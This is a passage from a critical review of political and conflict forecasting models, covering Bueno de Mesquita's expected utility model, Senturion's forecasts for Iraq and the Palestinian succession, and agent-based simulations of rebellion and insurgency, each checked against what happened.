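In a 2009 review, Tetlock called Bueno de Mesquita's record impressive and noted that few social scientists track the accuracy of their forecasts. But he argued that beating individual experts proves little if they are easy to beat. An average of several experts' forecasts usually beats them too. For example, if four experts forecast 40, 50, 70 and 80 and the outcome is 60, each is wrong by at least ten points, but their average is exactly right. A model that draws on several experts may benefit from the same cancelling of errors, whatever bargaining rules it uses.

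Bueno de Mesquita replied that experts are still the right standard for many purposes, because governments and businesses rely on them. He also pointed to hundreds of forecasts that he and others had published, or had accepted for publication, before the outcomes were known. One was that the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit would fail. He says most commentators expected otherwise when he wrote it.

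Bueno de Mesquita answered Tetlock's point about averaging with the European tests. These compare his model with an average of the stakeholders' positions, but Tetlock meant an average of the experts' forecasts. The two can differ widely. If every party to a dispute takes an extreme position at 0 or 100, the average position may be 50 even though all the experts expect one side to win outright. Tetlock's comparison would require several experts to make their own forecasts before supplying the model's inputs. Feder had the analysts' forecasts, but Bueno de Mesquita's account of Feder's results doesn't include an average of them.

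To answer Tetlock's point about false alarms, Bueno de Mesquita reexamined his forecasts of how democratic each country would be from 1981 to 2008. He checked whether the model had correctly predicted if each country's system of government would change at all. It was right about 70 of the 76 countries where it predicted change and 20 of the 22 where it predicted no change, for an accuracy of 92%. Always predicting change would have been 73% accurate.

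This success may have a simpler explanation in the model's inputs. Bueno de Mesquita assumed that countries with a perfect democracy score in 1980 had no flexibility, and in his model a stakeholder with zero flexibility can move only if another coerces it. His data contain exactly 22 such countries, including Sweden, Japan and the United States. If these are the 22 for which the model predicted no change, the same results follow from a simple rule that full democracies stay as they are and every other country changes at some point in 28 years. His theoretical reason for the assumption was that citizens of full democracies are too satisfied to rebel. But if the two groups of 22 are the same, we can't use the result to judge whether the bargaining part of the model works.

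Both men want open contests in which different methods answer the same questions. The published forecasts that Bueno de Mesquita cites are a partial substitute. The political scientists James Ray and Bruce Russett reviewed many of them in 1996 and found them about as reliable as Feder had. However, researchers choose which forecasts to publish, and journal editors may prefer surprising forecasts to cautious ones.

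### Two forecasts about Iran

Two of his best-known public forecasts concern Iran, and both can now be checked. In 1984 he published a forecast, based on the expected utility model, of who would lead the country after Ayatollah Khomeini. It pointed to two clerics, Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani. The following year, a clerical assembly instead chose Hossein Ali Montazeri as the future leader, but Khomeini dismissed him in March 1989 and died that June. Khamenei became supreme leader, and Rafsanjani became president two months later.

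This forecast was a success, made five years ahead and contrary to the official plan. But both men were already prominent in 1984, when Khamenei was president and Rafsanjani was speaker of parliament, so a forecaster who simply picked the holders of the highest offices might have named them too.

The second forecast comes from a public talk in 2009, in which Bueno de Mesquita said Iran would make a little weapons-grade fuel to show that it could, but wouldn't build a bomb. He expected it to make the fuel within about two years. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%. Iran began enriching to nearly 20% in 2010 and reached 60% only in 2021. When Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% and no known bomb.

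He was therefore right for at least sixteen years that Iran would not build a bomb, but wrong about how quickly it would approach the threshold. Iran not building a bomb was also the likelier outcome from the start, because very few countries have ever built nuclear weapons and American intelligence agencies had said publicly in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons programme four years earlier. After 2009, Iran's leaders also faced many pressures that nobody could have entered into the model at the time, including a cyberattack on their centrifuges, the 2015 nuclear agreement and the American withdrawal from it in 2018.

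## What did bargaining models predict about real insurgencies?

The two Iranian forecasts concerned a government's choices. Forecasts about armed groups are rarer, and the most detailed set comes from Senturion, a bargaining model. Abdollahian and colleagues describe three applications: Iraq after the 2003 invasion, the Iraqi election of January 2005, and the succession to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. They call the model "uncannily accurate". Most of the forecasts are specific enough to check against events.

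### From experts' scores to a forecast

Like the expected utility model, Senturion starts from experts' scores for position, influence and salience. In each round the program works through five questions:

1. Which position would win at the moment?
2. Given that position, which stakeholders are taking risks?
3. Does each stakeholder see each of the others as a helper or an opponent?
4. Who will make which proposals to whom?
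5. Who will change position as a result?

The next round starts from these new positions, and the simulation stops when the stakeholders see nothing more to gain from talking. The analyst then forecasts consensus if most of the important stakeholders have gathered around one position, and conflict if they haven't. Conflict here need not mean violence.

Senturion's equations are proprietary, and Abdollahian and colleagues didn't publish the experts' numerical scores or a general rule for converting rounds into dates. In the Palestinian study, eight rounds represented 10 to 14 weeks, or about nine to twelve days each. They give no such figure for Iraq, although they say the model predicted the order and timing of defections there.

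### Iraq after the invasion

The Iraqi project began in November 2002, four months before the invasion. Specialists from the Brookings Institution, the RAND Corporation and the National Defense University supplied the scores from unclassified information. Over the next year and a half, each new simulation started from the positions that the previous one had predicted. This made the later forecasts a harder test than if the experts had rescored everyone after reading the latest news. The team updated the list of stakeholders when American forces killed or captured someone important, and in August 2003 it added two more, including Ahmed Chalabi, a returned exile whom the United States had sponsored.

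The simulations correctly predicted that the regime would fall quickly and that violence would then persist and attract wider support. The table assesses the more specific forecasts, all made by May 2004, against the public record, because Abdollahian and colleagues cite no evidence of outcomes for this case. Their chart of the model's "track record" on Iraq lists only the predictions.

| Forecast | What happened | Assessment |
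|---|---|---|
| Saddam's security services and Special Republican Guard will form the core of an armed resistance | Former members of these organisations led much of the early insurgency | Specific and right |
| The former regular army will actively oppose the United States | Many ex-soldiers joined the insurgents, and many others joined the new security forces | Partly right |
| Al-Sadr will become a vocal opponent in early 2004 | He denounced the occupation and founded a militia in 2003, and the militia rose up in April 2004 | Right about the direction, but late unless only the uprising counts |
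| Chalabi will be only a temporary ally | Iraqi police and American troops raided his house in May 2004 | Specific and right |
| The Iraqi Governing Council, which the occupying powers appointed, will consistently support the United States | It usually did, but several members condemned the assault on Fallujah in April 2004 | Mostly right, and likely anyway |
| The senior Shiite cleric Ali al-Sistani will stay neutral | He didn't call for armed resistance, but he forced the United States to drop a plan for choosing a government | Depends on what "neutral" means |
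| Competing parties will thwart the new government | That plan collapsed, but an interim government took office in June 2004 | Vague, and at best half right |
| The Kurds will briefly oppose US interests and then support them again | Kurdish leaders remained American allies | Right about the end, doubtful about the break |
| Sunni and Shiite opponents will cooperate against US forces | Some did in April 2004, but by 2006 Sunni and Shiite militias were killing each other's civilians on a large scale | Right briefly, then wrong |
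| Open internal war is "high and imminent" | Full-scale sectarian war followed the bombing of a Shiite shrine in February 2006 | Right about the danger, but much too early |
| Saddam's capture will not change the predictions | The insurgency continued | Right, but hard to get wrong |
| France and Russia will increasingly oppose US interests after the transfer of power | Both voted for the transfer at the United Nations and agreed in November 2004 to cancel most of Iraq's debt | Probably wrong |

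The forecast about Saddam's security services is the most relevant to insurgency because it specified both who would fight and that they would keep fighting. It is less clear how much the bargaining calculations contributed to it. The experts already regarded these groups as well armed, well trained and extremely loyal to Saddam, so they presumably placed them at the hostile end of the scale from the start. The forecast would then have required no change in the groups' position.

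Al-Sadr and Chalabi are better evidence for the model, because it predicted that they would change sides or harden their positions. The State Department and the CIA had distrusted Chalabi for years, so his defection would have surprised the Pentagon more than it surprised them.

The forecast about the regular army may have been right for a reason that wasn't in the model. On 23 May 2003 the American administrator in Baghdad dissolved the Iraqi armed forces, which left hundreds of thousands of men without jobs. If the forecast came before that order, the model can't have included one of the main reasons soldiers turned against the occupation.

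Abdollahian and colleagues consider cooperation between Sunnis and Shiites one of their most important findings and say they forecast it months before the war. Their setup may explain both the early success and the later failure. Their line measured only attitudes to the US presence, so Sunni and Shiite militants who wanted the Americans to leave were close together on it, and neighbours in a spatial model are natural allies. The line could not show that the two groups disagreed about who should rule Iraq afterwards. A model with several issues, such as KTAB, could at least have included that dispute.

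The team said that Saddam's capture in December 2003 wouldn't change its predictions, but also that his removal would make Shiite groups oppose the United States more vigorously and would solidify violent opposition. These predictions were almost impossible to refute because they would have fitted either a steady insurgency or a growing one. Only a lasting fall in violence would have counted against them. American military deaths fell to about 20 in February 2004 but rose to more than 130 in April.

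Abdollahian and colleagues admit that Senturion overestimated how willing European governments would be to support US-led operations. They attribute this to entering France and Germany as single stakeholders, although leaders in both countries faced pressure at home. This is plausible, since the German chancellor had just won re-election while campaigning against the war. But the team also entered "the Sunni masses" as one stakeholder. If a lack of detail caused the errors about Europe, it could have caused errors about Iraq too.

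The forecast about France and Russia also has a dating problem. Abdollahian and colleagues place the transfer of power on 30 June 2003, which is probably a misprint for 2004. The United States handed over sovereignty on 28 June 2004, two days ahead of schedule. The Americans and the Governing Council agreed on the June 2004 deadline only in November 2003, so a forecast that depended on it can't have been among the earliest.

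### The January 2005 election

The second study was about who would support the election of a new Iraqi assembly. Experts from US intelligence agencies and the Washington Institute for Near East Policy supplied scores by 30 December 2004, a month before the vote. Abdollahian and colleagues list nine forecasts and this time compare each with press reports.

| Forecast | Outcome they report | Assessment |
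|---|---|---|
| Insurgents will continue the scope and pace of their attacks | Attacks continued through the election | Right, but predicts no change |
| Al-Sistani's followers and secular Shiites will vote | Both voted in large numbers | Right, but they already strongly supported the election |
| Al-Sadr's followers will be indecisive | They neither boycotted nor endorsed the election | Fairly specific and right |
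| Secular Sunnis and Sunni tribal elders will stay neutral | Sunnis disproportionately stayed at home | Untestable from this evidence |
| The Kurds will strongly support the election | They turned out in large numbers | Right, but very likely anyway |
| Tension between Kurds and Shiites will remain high | It appeared to remain high | Vague, and predicts no change |
| Abu Musab al-Zarqawi and other foreign insurgents will have little success in undermining support | The election went ahead with high Shiite turnout | Right about Shiites, unclear about Sunnis |
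| The World Bank and International Monetary Fund will withdraw support | Unclear | Unconfirmed |
| France, Russia and Germany will increasingly support the election | France and Germany praised it, and Russia's response was ambiguous | Partly confirmed |

None of the nine forecasts is clearly wrong. Five of them were forecasts that a group or a tension would stay as it was, and someone who knew Iraq could have made those by assuming that nothing would change in a month. The last two are the clearest predictions of change, and they are also the ones whose outcomes Abdollahian and colleagues describe as unclear or ambiguous.

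How to interpret the Sunni forecast depends heavily on what a position means. Turnout was about 2% in Anbar, the largest mainly Sunni province. Some Sunnis stayed at home because they supported a boycott, some because they feared attack and some because they didn't care. Only those who didn't care were neutral in the ordinary sense.

The team also used the model to test what American commanders might do. A reduction in coalition troops would have had little effect on Iraqi attitudes. The results for increases were as follows:

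| Increase in coalition military strength | Predicted effect on support for the election |
|---|---|
| 25% | Neutral Iraqis support it |
| 50% | Neutral Iraqis and some opponents support it |
| 75–100% | Neutral Iraqis support it, but the gain is smaller than with 50% |

The mix of American and allied troops made no difference in these simulations, but United Nations peacekeepers could have achieved the same results with fewer people.

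These forecasts can't be tested, because the United States increased its force for the election by only about 9%, from 138,000 to 150,000. Abdollahian and colleagues explain the effect of more troops by saying that Iraqis would have felt safer, but safety isn't one of the scores they describe. They may have represented a larger army by raising the coalition's influence, in which case neutral groups moved in the simulation because a stronger stakeholder pulled them, whether or not they felt safer. The smaller gain above 50% is also hard to interpret. Too many foreign soldiers might cause resentment, but the drop could also be a product of the calculation, since small changes in the inputs produced large jumps in the reconstruction of the expected utility model.

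The simulation also suggested that former members of Saddam's regime could win over neutral Iraqis if they attacked only the coalition's forces and closest allies. Abdollahian and colleagues acknowledge that they can't assess this finding because the insurgents didn't change their tactics.

Some of their advice looks better in hindsight. They suggested offering young men in the Sunni tribes a modest payment to stay neutral, after which the elders might support the election. Bueno de Mesquita (2009), in *The Predictioneer's Game*, says that the United States later paid 60,000 to 70,000 former insurgents about ten dollars a day, when the average income in Iraq was six dollars, and that they became defenders of American interests. This only partly matches the simulation, in which the young men came before the elders. In Anbar the tribal leaders turned against al-Qaeda first, in 2006, after its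 fighters had murdered several of them, so money wasn't the only reason for the change.

### The succession to Arafat

The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) commissioned the third study, on whether Palestinians would accept Mahmoud Abbas (Abu Mazen) as Arafat's successor. The simulation predicted that they would, that he would share power with his rivals and that armed groups wouldn't oppose him for long. Abbas won the presidential election on 9 January 2005.

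Abdollahian and colleagues say that they gathered the experts' scores on 2 November 2004, "immediately following Arafat's death", but Arafat was in a hospital near Paris that day and died on 11 November. The forecasts are more impressive if the experts gave their scores on 2 November, before there was a vacancy. If they gave them just after the death, they probably already knew that the Palestine Liberation Organization had chosen Abbas as its chairman within hours, and the support of the old guard in Fatah, Arafat's party, would have been easy to predict.

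Fatah's central committee did endorse Abbas in the fourth week of November. The forecast that Israel and European governments would accept him was also right, but they had wanted to deal with him since his brief term as prime minister in 2003. The simulation predicted that he would quickly win over Mohammed Dahlan and Faruq al-Qaddumi, and both endorsed him by 22 November. Al-Qaddumi's endorsement was harder to predict, because he had opposed the Oslo peace accords, while Dahlan had been Abbas's security minister.

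The predicted accommodation with Musa Arafat, a security chief in Gaza and a relative of the late leader, is hard to score. Press reports in November described a reconciliation between him and Dahlan under Abbas's guidance, but gunmen murdered Musa Arafat the following September.

A more specific forecast was that the Al Aqsa Martyrs' Brigades, a militia linked to Fatah, would begin as Abbas's most determined opponents and support him once most other groups had done so. Factions of the Brigades issued a joint statement supporting him on 28 November, after the Fatah leaders had declared their support. This is the best of the Palestinian forecasts because it concerned an armed group and predicted both a change and the order of events.

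Marwan Barghouti, a popular Fatah leader in an Israeli prison, was the main risk in the simulation. An alliance between him and the Brigades or the Islamist movement Hamas could have led to a violent transition, but the model predicted that he wouldn't oppose Abbas. Barghouti endorsed Abbas on 26 November but entered the race on 1 December, contrary to the forecast. He withdrew on 12 December, so the forecast was right in the end.

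The prediction for Hamas failed more seriously. In the third round of the simulation, the new coalition persuaded Hamas to back Abbas. Abdollahian and colleagues explain that Hamas and the Brigades would realise they had to support him or be isolated. Hamas did soften somewhat, agreeing to a truce in March 2005. But it boycotted the presidential election, and it won 74 of the 132 seats in the January 2006 parliamentary election, defeating Fatah. By that October the two movements' fighters were killing each other in Gaza.

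Senturion's builders expect a forecast to be useful for two years, and all of this happened within that time. Their paper came out in July 2006, six months after Hamas's victory, but its table of Palestinian outcomes has no row for Hamas. In a footnote, they say only that Fatah was still the major party "to a lesser extent".

The builders forecast the succession well, and they could reply that they were asked about a succession that would take 10 to 14 weeks, not about later elections. But the reasoning behind their Hamas forecast was wrong. By the end of the simulation, every stakeholder supported Abbas's coalition, including Hezbollah, Iran, Syria and the Israeli right. In the model, an isolated stakeholder has to give way to stronger rivals. Hamas had its own fighters, money and voters, so it could stay isolated until it was strong enough to compete.

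### How far to trust Senturion's record

Two of the four authors, Mark Abdollahian and Brian Efird, were executives of Sentia Group, the company that developed Senturion, so they had an interest in the results. The team also chose which cases to publish and describes them as "a portion" of the model's record. If the company had run thirty studies and published the best three, those three would look good even if the model was mediocre.

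None of the forecasts has a probability attached, so we can't calculate a Brier score or tell whether the forecast of Hamas's conversion meant that it was almost certain or only slightly more likely than not. The input scores are also missing, so we can't check whether several rounds of bargaining gave better forecasts than the weighted mean and median of the initial positions. Achen made that comparison for the European Union.

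There are no rival forecasts of the same events. Abdollahian and colleagues say that analysts' predictions are typically accurate 45% to 65% of the time, but that figure comes from other questions. An analyst asked in December 2004 whether the Kurds would support the election would surely have had a better chance of being right.

For outside confirmation, they cite favourable assessments by the DIA and the Office of the Secretary of Defense in a document titled *Predictive Analysis Pre-Select Business Case*, but they don't reproduce its findings or scoring method. The title suggests it was meant to help decide whether to invest in such tools. The document is dated 7 February 2005, almost a year before Hamas's victory. The DIA had itself commissioned the Palestinian study.

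Still, the record deserves some credit. The team says it briefed senior officials on each analysis well before the events, and the forecasts name people and groups, so they can be proved wrong. The team admitted the failure on Europe and reported that some outcomes were unclear. Its pessimism about Iraq was more accurate than the expectations of the people in charge. According to RUSI's *War Without Consequences* (2008), it had become "an article of faith" in Britain and the United States that those leaders hadn't properly considered what the war might unleash.

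But experts without a bargaining model had warned of the same danger. In January 2003 the US National Intelligence Council advised that Iraqi groups might fight each other after Saddam fell and that remnants of his regime might wage a guerrilla war. Senturion did better than the war's planners, who ignored these analysts, but there is no evidence that it did better than the analysts themselves.

### Pakistan's militants

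Bueno de Mesquita's newer model forecast that the influence of the Taliban and al-Qaeda in Pakistan would grow. The forecasts came from student projects in 2008 and 2009. In *Predicting Policy Choices*, he explains that undergraduates in his New York University seminar on foreign crises assembled the data.

The insurgency did grow at first. *The War on Terror and the Crisis in Pakistan*, published by E-International Relations, describes how the Taliban expanded into the Swat valley in the first half of 2009, made a truce with the government and then advanced into neighbouring Buner. The army then drove them out of much of Swat in the middle of the year. However, the insurgency was already growing when the students made their forecasts. A report in VQR, an American literary magazine, dates the militants' campaign from the summer of 2007, when the army stormed the Red Mosque in Islamabad. The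 security analysis site OODA Loop noted that attacks had reached a new peak in 2008 and, without using a bargaining model, expected them to keep increasing in 2009. The students' general forecast of growth is therefore weak evidence for such a model.

A 2009 *New York Times* article, quoted on Duck of Minerva, reported a more distinctive forecast, that doubling annual US aid to Pakistan from $700 million to $1.5 billion would significantly increase American influence and make the militants' influence "drop drastically". The reason was that corrupt rural officials would then earn more by helping the Americans than by helping the Taliban.

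Congress came close to testing this prediction in October 2009, when it authorised $1.5 billion a year in civilian aid to Pakistan for five years. The predicted change didn't follow. The Pakistani Taliban continued to carry out large attacks, and relations between the two governments deteriorated badly in 2011, when American commandos killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan without telling its government. But by the end of 2010 American agencies had spent only about $180 million of the first year's money, so a defender of the model could say that the condition was never met. To make such a forecast testable, its author would have to specify whether the aid had to be promised or paid, and how soon the militants should weaken.

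In February 2010, Bueno de Mesquita judged the forecasts about Pakistan in his 2009 book "quite accurate", particularly those about how the government would pursue the militants. But he says the forecasts covered 2010 and 2011, so almost all of that period was still to come when he reviewed them.

The published sample of questions that analysts put to his older model includes one about what stand Pakistan would take on the Soviet occupation of Afghanistan. That question concerns a neighbouring government's policy rather than the insurgency itself, and neither its date nor the model's forecast is public.

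### Iraq after the Americans left

In October 2009 Bueno de Mesquita predicted that if the United States withdrew the 50,000 troops it planned to leave in Iraq, Sunni interests under Vice President Tariq al-Hashimi would become a threat to the Shiite-led government. He saw a significant probability that Iran would then intervene militarily, suppress the Sunnis and turn Iraq into a vassal. He predicted that none of this would happen if the troops stayed.

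The last US troops left Iraq in December 2011. Within days the government issued a warrant for al-Hashimi's arrest on terrorism charges, and he fled the country. The forecast was therefore wrong about who would threaten the government. But a Sunni threat did emerge. In June 2014 the jihadist group Islamic State captured Mosul, and Iran sent commanders, weapons and support for Shiite militias.

The forecast arguably predicted a Sunni challenge and an Iranian response. But the challenge came two and a half years after the withdrawal, from insurgents the forecast hadn't mentioned, and the United States also intervened on the government's side. Iran gained a great deal of influence, but Iraq didn't become its vassal. There is no way to check the claim that keeping the troops there would have prevented all this, because they left.

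### Al-Qaeda and the 2004 American election

In 2004, the Pentagon asked Bueno de Mesquita whether al-Qaeda would attack the United States before that November's presidential election, as it had attacked Madrid before Spain's election. In a 2007 profile published by the Hoover Institution, he recalls predicting that it would not, and that al-Qaeda's second-in-command, Ayman al-Zawahiri, would reappear around Thanksgiving. There was no attack, and al-Zawahiri released a video at the end of November.

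The profile appeared three years later, so it isn't an independent record of what he told the Pentagon. An attack was also unlikely anyway, because al-Qaeda hadn't carried one out in the United States since September 2001. The second prediction was more specific, but al-Zawahiri had also released recordings in September and October, so another within a few weeks wasn't very surprising.

### Northern Ireland

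The clearest comparison between a bargaining model and a rival method on an armed conflict comes from Northern Ireland, where the 1998 Good Friday Agreement was meant to end three decades of violence. In *The expected prospects for peace in northern Ireland*, Bueno de Mesquita, McDermott and Cope (2000) compared their May 1999 forecasts of how the parties would implement the agreement with events up to August 2000.

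The researchers compared the expected utility model with prospect theory, a psychological theory in which people take more risks to avoid losses than to make gains. Prospect theory's predictions were right 40% to 70% of the time, depending on how one interpreted "implementation", while the expected utility model was right on every issue they evaluated. They attribute the difference to strategic interaction, since the expected utility model considers how each party will respond to the others, but prospect theory treats each party's choice separately.

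This is better evidence than Senturion's because the study has a stated forecast date, a fixed period and a competing theory for comparison. But prospect theory was a weak competitor for predicting negotiations, for the reason the researchers give, and they scored their own forecasts. The period also ended before the parties had settled disarmament, one of the most difficult issues. The Irish Republican Army (IRA), the main republican armed group, gave up its first weapons in October 2001 and finished disarming in 2005.

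Marie Besançon's later study of IRA disarmament, *Women in the Northern Ireland Peace Process*, shows how hard it can be to obtain a model's inputs. In January 2003 she conducted twelve interviews, most lasting an hour or less, with members of the parties and their deputies. She asked them to place every stakeholder on a scale from 0 (no disarmament) to 100 (complete disarmament and disbandment of the IRA). The participants largely agreed about how much power each party had, but they differed considerably about the scale itself and how much each party cared.

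Almost all the interviewees left out the loyalist paramilitaries, the armed groups on the Protestant side. Only a deputy from the Northern Ireland Women's Coalition, one of the smallest parties, included any. Shortly after the interviews, loyalist groups were involved in several killings and attempted bombings. The Democratic Unionist Party, which became the largest party in Northern Ireland that November, wasn't taking part in the talks. Both of its representatives withdrew from their interviews, so Besançon had to rely on its rivals to judge its position.

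## How do individual choices add up to an insurgency?

Bargaining models treat a whole movement as one stakeholder, and Senturion's builders even did this with "the Sunni masses". But a movement can fight only if enough people join it, hide it or at least keep quiet about it. Some researchers model those choices by simulating hundreds of individuals who follow simple rules. Others, mostly economists, calculate what governments, rebels and civilians would do if each chose the best response to the others.

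Such work can explain a pattern, estimate an effect or forecast an event. A model explains a pattern, such as long periods of calm broken by riots, if its rules produce something similar. Estimating an effect means measuring how much one thing changes another, such as how many attacks a dollar of aid prevents. A conflict researcher may be able to do either without being able to forecast an event, just as a doctor can estimate how much smoking raises the risk of cancer without knowing which smokers will get it.

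### A rule for joining a rebellion

*Modeling civil violence* (Epstein, 2002) describes a simulated population whose members move around a grid at random and decide in each round whether to rebel. Each person has a level of hardship between 0 and 1. Everyone shares one view of the government's legitimacy, also between 0 and 1. Then:

grievance = hardship × (1 − legitimacy).

Hardship therefore causes no grievance if people fully accept the government. Epstein's example is London during the German bombing of the Second World War.

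People also consider the risk of arrest, which they judge from what they can see nearby:

arrest risk = 1 − exp(−k × police ÷ active rebels).

The person deciding counts as one of the rebels. Epstein set k at 2.3, so that the risk is about 90% when one officer faces one rebel. Each person multiplies this risk by a personal level of risk aversion, and rebels if

grievance − risk aversion × arrest risk > threshold.

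A person with hardship of 0.8, under a government with legitimacy of 0.5, has a grievance of 0.40. The person joins the rebellion if grievance exceeds perceived risk by more than the threshold of 0.1. With one police officer per rebel, the arrest risk is 90%. For a person with risk aversion of 0.5, the perceived risk is then 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.45. The difference is −0.05, so the person stays quiet. With one officer for every four rebels, the arrest risk falls to 44% and the perceived risk to 0.22. The difference rises to 0.18 and the person joins, although nothing about the person or the government has changed. The person switches at about 2.5 rebels per officer.

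This is decision theory rather than game theory, because people react to how many others are rebelling now but don't try to anticipate what anyone will do next. Police officers simply arrest a random rebel within view. Prisoners later leave jail as aggrieved as before.

### Why calm can end suddenly

Suppose five people, each with a risk aversion of 0.5, meet near one police officer. The table shows how much grievance each would need to join, and how much each has in two invented crowds.

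| Rebels, including the person deciding | Arrest risk | Grievance needed | Grievance in crowd A | Grievance in crowd B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 68% | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 54% | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 44% | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 37% | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

In crowd A, each person who rebels makes it safe enough for the next, until all five rebel. In crowd B, the second person holds back, so the others do too, and the officer arrests the lone protester. The average grievance in the two crowds differs by only 0.004, too little for any opinion survey to detect. *Understanding the Dynamics of Violent Political Revolutions in an Agent-Based Framework* connects this mechanism to the sociologist Mark Granovetter's theory that each person joins a riot once enough others have.

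Epstein's simulated society stays calm for long periods and then erupts when angry people happen to gather where there are few police. He counted an outburst whenever more than 50 people were rebelling at once. Over 100,000 rounds, the average wait between outbursts was 60 rounds, with a standard deviation of 55. Waits longer than 30 rounds closely followed an exponential distribution. If that holds, after 30 calm rounds the chance of an outburst in the next round stays the same however long the calm lasts.

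Epstein also suggested a measure of tension as a warning sign. It rises when many aggrieved people who aren't especially afraid of risk are staying quiet, and it rose before each outburst in the simulation. But to use it in a real country, a forecaster would have to measure anger that people are hiding from the police, and Epstein did not claim to have measured hardship or legitimacy anywhere.

The model's published rules may not be enough to produce these sudden outbursts. *Rebellion*, a version distributed with the simulation software NetLogo, produced them only after its developers rounded the ratio of police to rebels down to a whole number. With rounding, the arrest risk is zero when rebels outnumber the police nearby, and at least 90% otherwise.

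In one of Epstein's runs, legitimacy is 0.82, so nobody's grievance can exceed 0.18. Hardship and risk aversion are spread evenly between 0 and 1. By a rough calculation, about 2% of people would rebel at an arrest risk of 90%, about 4% if there were one officer for every four rebels, and 44% if there were no risk at all. The first rebels therefore bring in few others under the smooth formula, but rounding removes the risk once they outnumber the police, so they can bring in almost half of the people around them. This is a much stronger assumption than the one in the published formula, though a crowd may well believe that a few officers can't arrest anyone.

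Epstein also compared a gradual loss of legitimacy with a sudden one. When legitimacy fell from 0.9 to 0.2 in small steps, no large outburst followed, because the police arrested the angriest people one by one before they could draw in others. A single drop from 0.9 to 0.7 did cause a large outburst. However, jail terms in these runs had no upper limit, so people arrested early were mostly gone for good. If they had returned after a few rounds, the gradual decline might have ended differently. Gradual cuts in the number of police did eventually cause a rebellion, which Epstein relates to Alexis de Tocqueville's remark that people often revolt when an oppressive government eases its pressure on them.

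In a second version, members of two ethnic groups kill each other and peacekeepers arrest killers from either side. Legitimacy now means how far each group accepts the other's right to exist. With legitimacy at 0.8 and no peacekeepers, one group wiped out the other in all 30 runs, and which one survived was random. Larger peacekeeping forces delayed this on average, but with the same large force, some runs ended in genocide within tens of rounds while others were still going after 15,000. Gartzke argues that war is hard to predict because leaders hide what they know. This model is hard to predict even though nothing is hidden from the forecaster, because the outcome depends on who happens to meet whom.

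These simulations explain how unrest can erupt without warning, but the unrest they produce is closer to a riot than to an insurgency. Epstein didn't include leaders or rebel organisations, but the ICEWS definition of insurgency requires organised opposition. His simulated police also never change sides. *A dynamic model of nonviolent resistance strategy* describes a later model in which security forces and members of the elite can defect, as they have in many real revolutions.

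*An agent-based model of urban insurgence* reports that Fonoberova and colleagues validated an extension of Epstein's model with crime figures from 5,660 US cities. But a burglar doesn't need a crowd or a grievance against the state, so the model's success with crime data is weak evidence that it can explain rebellion.

### When soldiers create insurgents

*Governments, Civilians, and the Evolution of Insurgency* (Bennett 2008) models how the government's response changes civilians' feelings. Its standard simulation places 500 civilians and 100 soldiers on a grid. Each civilian has levels of anger and fear and a threshold for using violence, all between 0 and 1. A civilian whose anger exceeds both their fear and their threshold becomes an insurgent.

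In each round, one insurgent attacks a nearby soldier and the soldier strikes back. Effectiveness is the probability that this counterattack kills or captures the insurgent. Accuracy is the probability that any given civilian nearby escapes harm. For those who are harmed:

new fear = fear + 0.10 × (1 − fear)

new anger = anger + 0.05 × number of people harmed × (1 − anger).

The average civilian starts with anger of 0.25, fear of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.50. If three counterattacks each harm this civilian and four other people, anger rises to 0.68 and fear to 0.64, and the civilian becomes an insurgent. If the three counterattacks harm only this civilian, fear still rises to 0.64 but anger reaches only 0.36, and the civilian does not join the insurgency.

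Under the formulas, anger and fear close the distance to 1 at the same rate when a counterattack harms two people. A civilian who starts out more afraid than angry will never join if counterattacks harm two people or fewer. About ten civilians are in range of a typical counterattack, so one with 80% accuracy harms two on average.

Three individual runs show how different the results can be.

| Effectiveness | Accuracy | Result |
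|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | The insurgency ended after 22 rounds |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | It ended after about 250 rounds and 125 deaths |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | It ended after 4,598 rounds, with 125 of the 500 civilians left |

Bennett then ran 2,750 simulations covering 110 combinations of the two settings. When accuracy was 0.1, effectiveness had to fall to 0.5 before the average insurgency lasted 500 rounds, but when effectiveness was 0.1, accuracy had to fall only to 0.7. He concluded that avoiding harm to civilians matters more than catching the insurgent in any one counterattack.

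In those runs, a brutal government could always win in the end by killing almost everyone who might resist. When Bennett replaced each dead insurgent with a new civilian, some insurgencies never ended. Insurgencies lasted far longer if accuracy was below about 0.25, even when soldiers caught every attacker. Accuracy also seemed to have a tipping point. At an effectiveness of 0.1, reducing accuracy from 0.8 to 0.7 lengthened the average insurgency slightly, but reducing it from 0.7 to 0.6 lengthened it enormously.

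The comparison between accuracy and effectiveness depends partly on how Bennett defined them. A ten-point fall in accuracy harms about one more civilian in every counterattack, while a ten-point fall in effectiveness lets one more insurgent escape in every ten. It isn't surprising that the fall in accuracy does more damage. Bennett reports that the result held when he changed the size of the neighbourhood and how fast anger and fear grow. But an army choosing between better intelligence and more precise weapons would also need to know what each improvement costs.

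Bennett describes his results as hypotheses and didn't test them against real insurgencies, because nobody had suitable data on how armies were trained to treat civilians. He cites data on 129 insurgencies since 1955, in which a quarter ended within a year and half within four years, but the average length was seven years. The simulation can also produce many short insurgencies and a few very long ones, but so could many other models, including one in which governments differ only in strength.

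### Models fitted to Baghdad and Jerusalem

Nils Weidmann and Idean Salehyan (2013) simulated Baghdad to find out how much of the fall in violence there was due to the surge, the American reinforcement of 2007, and how much to Sunnis and Shiites no longer living side by side. In their model, as described in *Group Segregation and Urban Violence* (Bhavnani, Donnay and colleagues, 2013), insurgents attack either with a constant probability or with one that depends on the ethnic mix of the neighbourhood. Civilians are never violent, but they can move away. The police remove insurgents at a constant success rate.

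Weidmann and Salehyan gave the model data on where each group lived and chose the settings that made the simulated violence most closely resemble the real violence. They link the decline in violence to people moving away after deadly attacks. The resemblance isn't an independent test of the model, because they chose the settings to produce it. The model can show that segregation could explain the decline, but another model in which the surge had a stronger effect might fit about as well.

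Bhavnani and colleagues built a related model of Jerusalem with several differences. It has more than two groups, and any civilian may become violent. Policing suppresses violence in the short run but makes later clashes between civilians and the security forces more likely. The chance that a meeting turns violent depends on where people live and on social distance, which is the level of distrust and hostility between two groups. A person with a violence threshold of 0.6 is unlikely to attack someone from a group at a social distance of 0.4, but likely to attack someone from a group at 0.8.

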